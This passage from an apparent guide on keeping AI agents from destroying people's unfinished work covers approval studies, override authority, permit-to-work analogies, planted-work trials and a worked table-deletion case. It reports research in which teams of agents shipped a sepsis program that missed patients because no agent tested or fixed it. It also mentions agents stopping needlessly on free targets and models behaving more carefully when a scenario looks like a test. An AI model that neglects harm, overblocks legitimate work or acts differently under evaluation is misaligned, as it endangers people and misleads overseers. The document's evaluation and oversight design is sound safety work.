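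Hossain and colleagues tested the content of requests directly. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. Each of the 80 participants saw one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

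| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The better requests also took about twice as long to read as the short description, which is another reason to send fewer of them.

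A request to delete something should also show whether anyone can restore it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests.

### Who may override a warning

A person can normally lift a warning about their own work, for example by releasing their own lock. If they are away, the team follows its procedure for an absent worker's lock. When nobody knows whose work it is, or a check has failed, the owner of the system decides whether the agent can proceed. The user who assigned the task can't accept a risk on a colleague's behalf, and the agent can't override any warning. Each override should apply to only one change and be recorded with the name of the person who made it and their reason.

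Industrial plants give such decisions to one person because someone who knows about both jobs can most easily see how they might interact. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Permit to Work* policy (2026) lets only a sanctioning officer issue or withdraw a permit. Before issuing one, the officer must look for other live permits that could affect the job, and the officer may not also be in charge of that job. But everyone involved must stop work if they are in doubt and can stop safely. An agent's platform can copy this arrangement by letting any colleague halt a change but allowing only the system's owner to restart it.

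Adding approvers can weaken the check. Barrett and Scott consider it critical to know who "owns" a piece of equipment at any moment, and warn that routine signatures from a safety department can dilute the operating team's responsibility. Safety staff at some sites told them that the safety department had become the final check, although the operators knew the conditions better.

The person who approves a job also needs to see what it will affect. CCPS's *Common Elements* records that after two contractors died beside an opening in a nitrogen-filled reactor, investigators recommended that the requester and an operator visit the site of every proposed job. The Ministry of Defence doesn't allow officers to issue electronic permits remotely without a site visit. Similarly, the owner of a database can open a table before approving its deletion.

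One responsible person can become a bottleneck, so the owner needs a deputy who is available when the agent works. HSE advises companies to spread permits over the day or add authorisers at busy times. The Ministry of Defence requires sites to limit the number of live permits or provide more supervision.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Responsibility can also get lost among agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but behaved less safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

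In the main experiment, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents, all running the same Claude model. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models and measured the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

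With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 with the two weakest models. A second experiment used a news recommender, which had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that experiment, 3 points.

The table gives each arrangement's improvement over the basic team, in percentage points, after allowing for differences between the models.

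| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the finished program had to achieve.

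Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and when they did see it miss patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers didn't control them. In the same analysis for the recommender, they accounted for only 16% of the gap. A safety lead alone also had almost no effect in the recommender.

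In experiments, having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were responsible for the whole program's safety. A team of agents working on a shared system could therefore miss human work if they all have the same general instruction to watch for it. It is probably better to have one agent search for human work across everything the team will change, and to give that agent the power to stop the others. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments used only Claude models and involved no human colleagues.

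### Testing the whole procedure

Industrial companies test their permit systems with audits. The Ministry of Defence requires spot checks, periodic audits and a management review at least every three years. But audits can become a formality. Riley and Weyman found that monitoring was generally poor and that most companies only checked once a year whether people had filled in old permits properly. One company proudly told Barrett and Scott how many audits it had done and seemed unconcerned that many of the permits were defective.

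An agent's logs can show that it searched the ticket queue, but not that the search would have found a colleague's work. A team should therefore also sample completed changes and ask the people who use those systems whether they had unfinished work there at the time.

Planted-work trials test whether an agent proceeds, waits or asks when it should, without putting anyone's real work at risk. Testers build a realistic copy of the shared system, leave a person's unfinished job in it, and give the agent a task that would damage that job. They can base the jobs on the team's own incidents and near misses, and vary the evidence available to the agent. For example, one job might have a ticket on hold, while another has no ticket and only half-converted tables. Other trials need a target that nobody is working on, because otherwise an agent that never did anything would get a perfect score.

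The trials give two rates:

- The missed-work rate is the share of trials with planted work in which the agent makes the damaging change anyway.
- The false-stop rate is the share of trials with a free target in which the agent fails to go ahead, or asks a question that the team's rules don't require.

A team has to report both how often its agent misses human work planted in a test and how often it stops when nobody else is working on the target. If an agent misses only 1% of planted work but stops on 40% of free targets, users will soon switch off its checks.

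Even with no misses in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true missed-work rate *q* is about 1%, because the chance of such a result, (1 − *q*)^300, falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%. A single miss raises the bound to about 1.6%. The team would need about 3,000 trials without a miss to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, an agent that can't recognise one sort of work will probably miss it in all 30 runs. In the worst case, the 300 runs give little more information than ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. The bound also applies only to work like the planted jobs. A model may also be more careful than usual if the scenario looks like a test.

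The share of changes that damage somebody's work is roughly the missed-work rate multiplied by the share of targets where people have unfinished work. If people have unfinished work on 10% of targets and the agent misses 1% of it, about one change in 1,000 does damage.

The people who approve requests also need testing. A team can occasionally show an approver a dangerous request that has no real command behind it, as Anthropic did.

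### A request to drop a table

At 17.50 on a Thursday, Tom asks an agent to drop `invoices_old`, a table in the billing database, because nobody uses it. Dropping a table deletes it and all its contents.

The agent finds one table with that name and records its permanent identifier. No application refers to the table, and nothing else in the database depends on it. The tickets, change calendar and pull requests contain no open work on it, but the agent can't read the finance team's queue. Nobody is connected to the table.

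But the query log shows that Priya, an accountant, read the table at 16.40. On Tuesday she also added a column called "checked", which is filled in for 1,900 of last year's 2,600 invoices. The agent concludes that somebody is probably partway through a job, so the chance of unfinished work is far above the limit for an irreversible action.

The agent considers renaming the table instead, which it could easily reverse. But if Priya has a report that runs overnight, it would fail. The agent estimates a 60% chance of unfinished work, two hours of harm if renaming disrupts that work, and a 90% chance that an answer by morning would reveal it. Multiplied together, these estimates mean that waiting would avoid about 65 minutes of expected harm. The disk has plenty of space, so a delay would do almost no harm, and the agent decides to wait.

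At 18.00 the agent writes to Priya: "Tom has asked me to delete the table `invoices_old` permanently. You added a `checked` column on Tuesday and read the table today. Are you still using it, and do you have another copy of your entries?" She has gone home and doesn't reply.

Tom says that finance moved to a new system last year and tells the agent to go ahead. He doesn't have the authority to accept the risk to Priya's work, so the agent asks Maria, who is responsible for the database. She tells it to wait. The agent doesn't lock the table overnight, because that could stop Priya from using it. It writes a handover record with the checks it made, the unanswered question and an instruction not to drop or rename the table until Priya has replied and Maria agrees.

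Priya answers on Friday morning. She is comparing the old invoices with the new system for the auditors and needs until Wednesday. Her notes exist only in that column. If the agent had dropped the table on Thursday evening, the previous night's backup would have restored it without her notes from Thursday.

On Wednesday afternoon Priya confirms that she has finished and exported her notes. A new session repeats every check, makes a backup and tests it by restoring it on a test server. With Maria's agreement, a script then locks the table, confirms that nobody has changed it since the checks, renames it and releases the lock. Maria schedules the deletion for after the next month-end, because some of finance's reports run only once a month.

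A report fails on the first of the month because it can't find the renamed table. The agent restores the old name within minutes, and Priya's team changes the report to use the new system. The agent renames the table again and waits through another month-end, and nothing fails. It repeats its checks and sends Maria a request with the table's identifier, the date it was last used and the location of the backup. She opens the table, sees nothing new and approves the request. The script locks the table, checks it once more and drops it, and the agent tells Tom and Priya that the table is gone.
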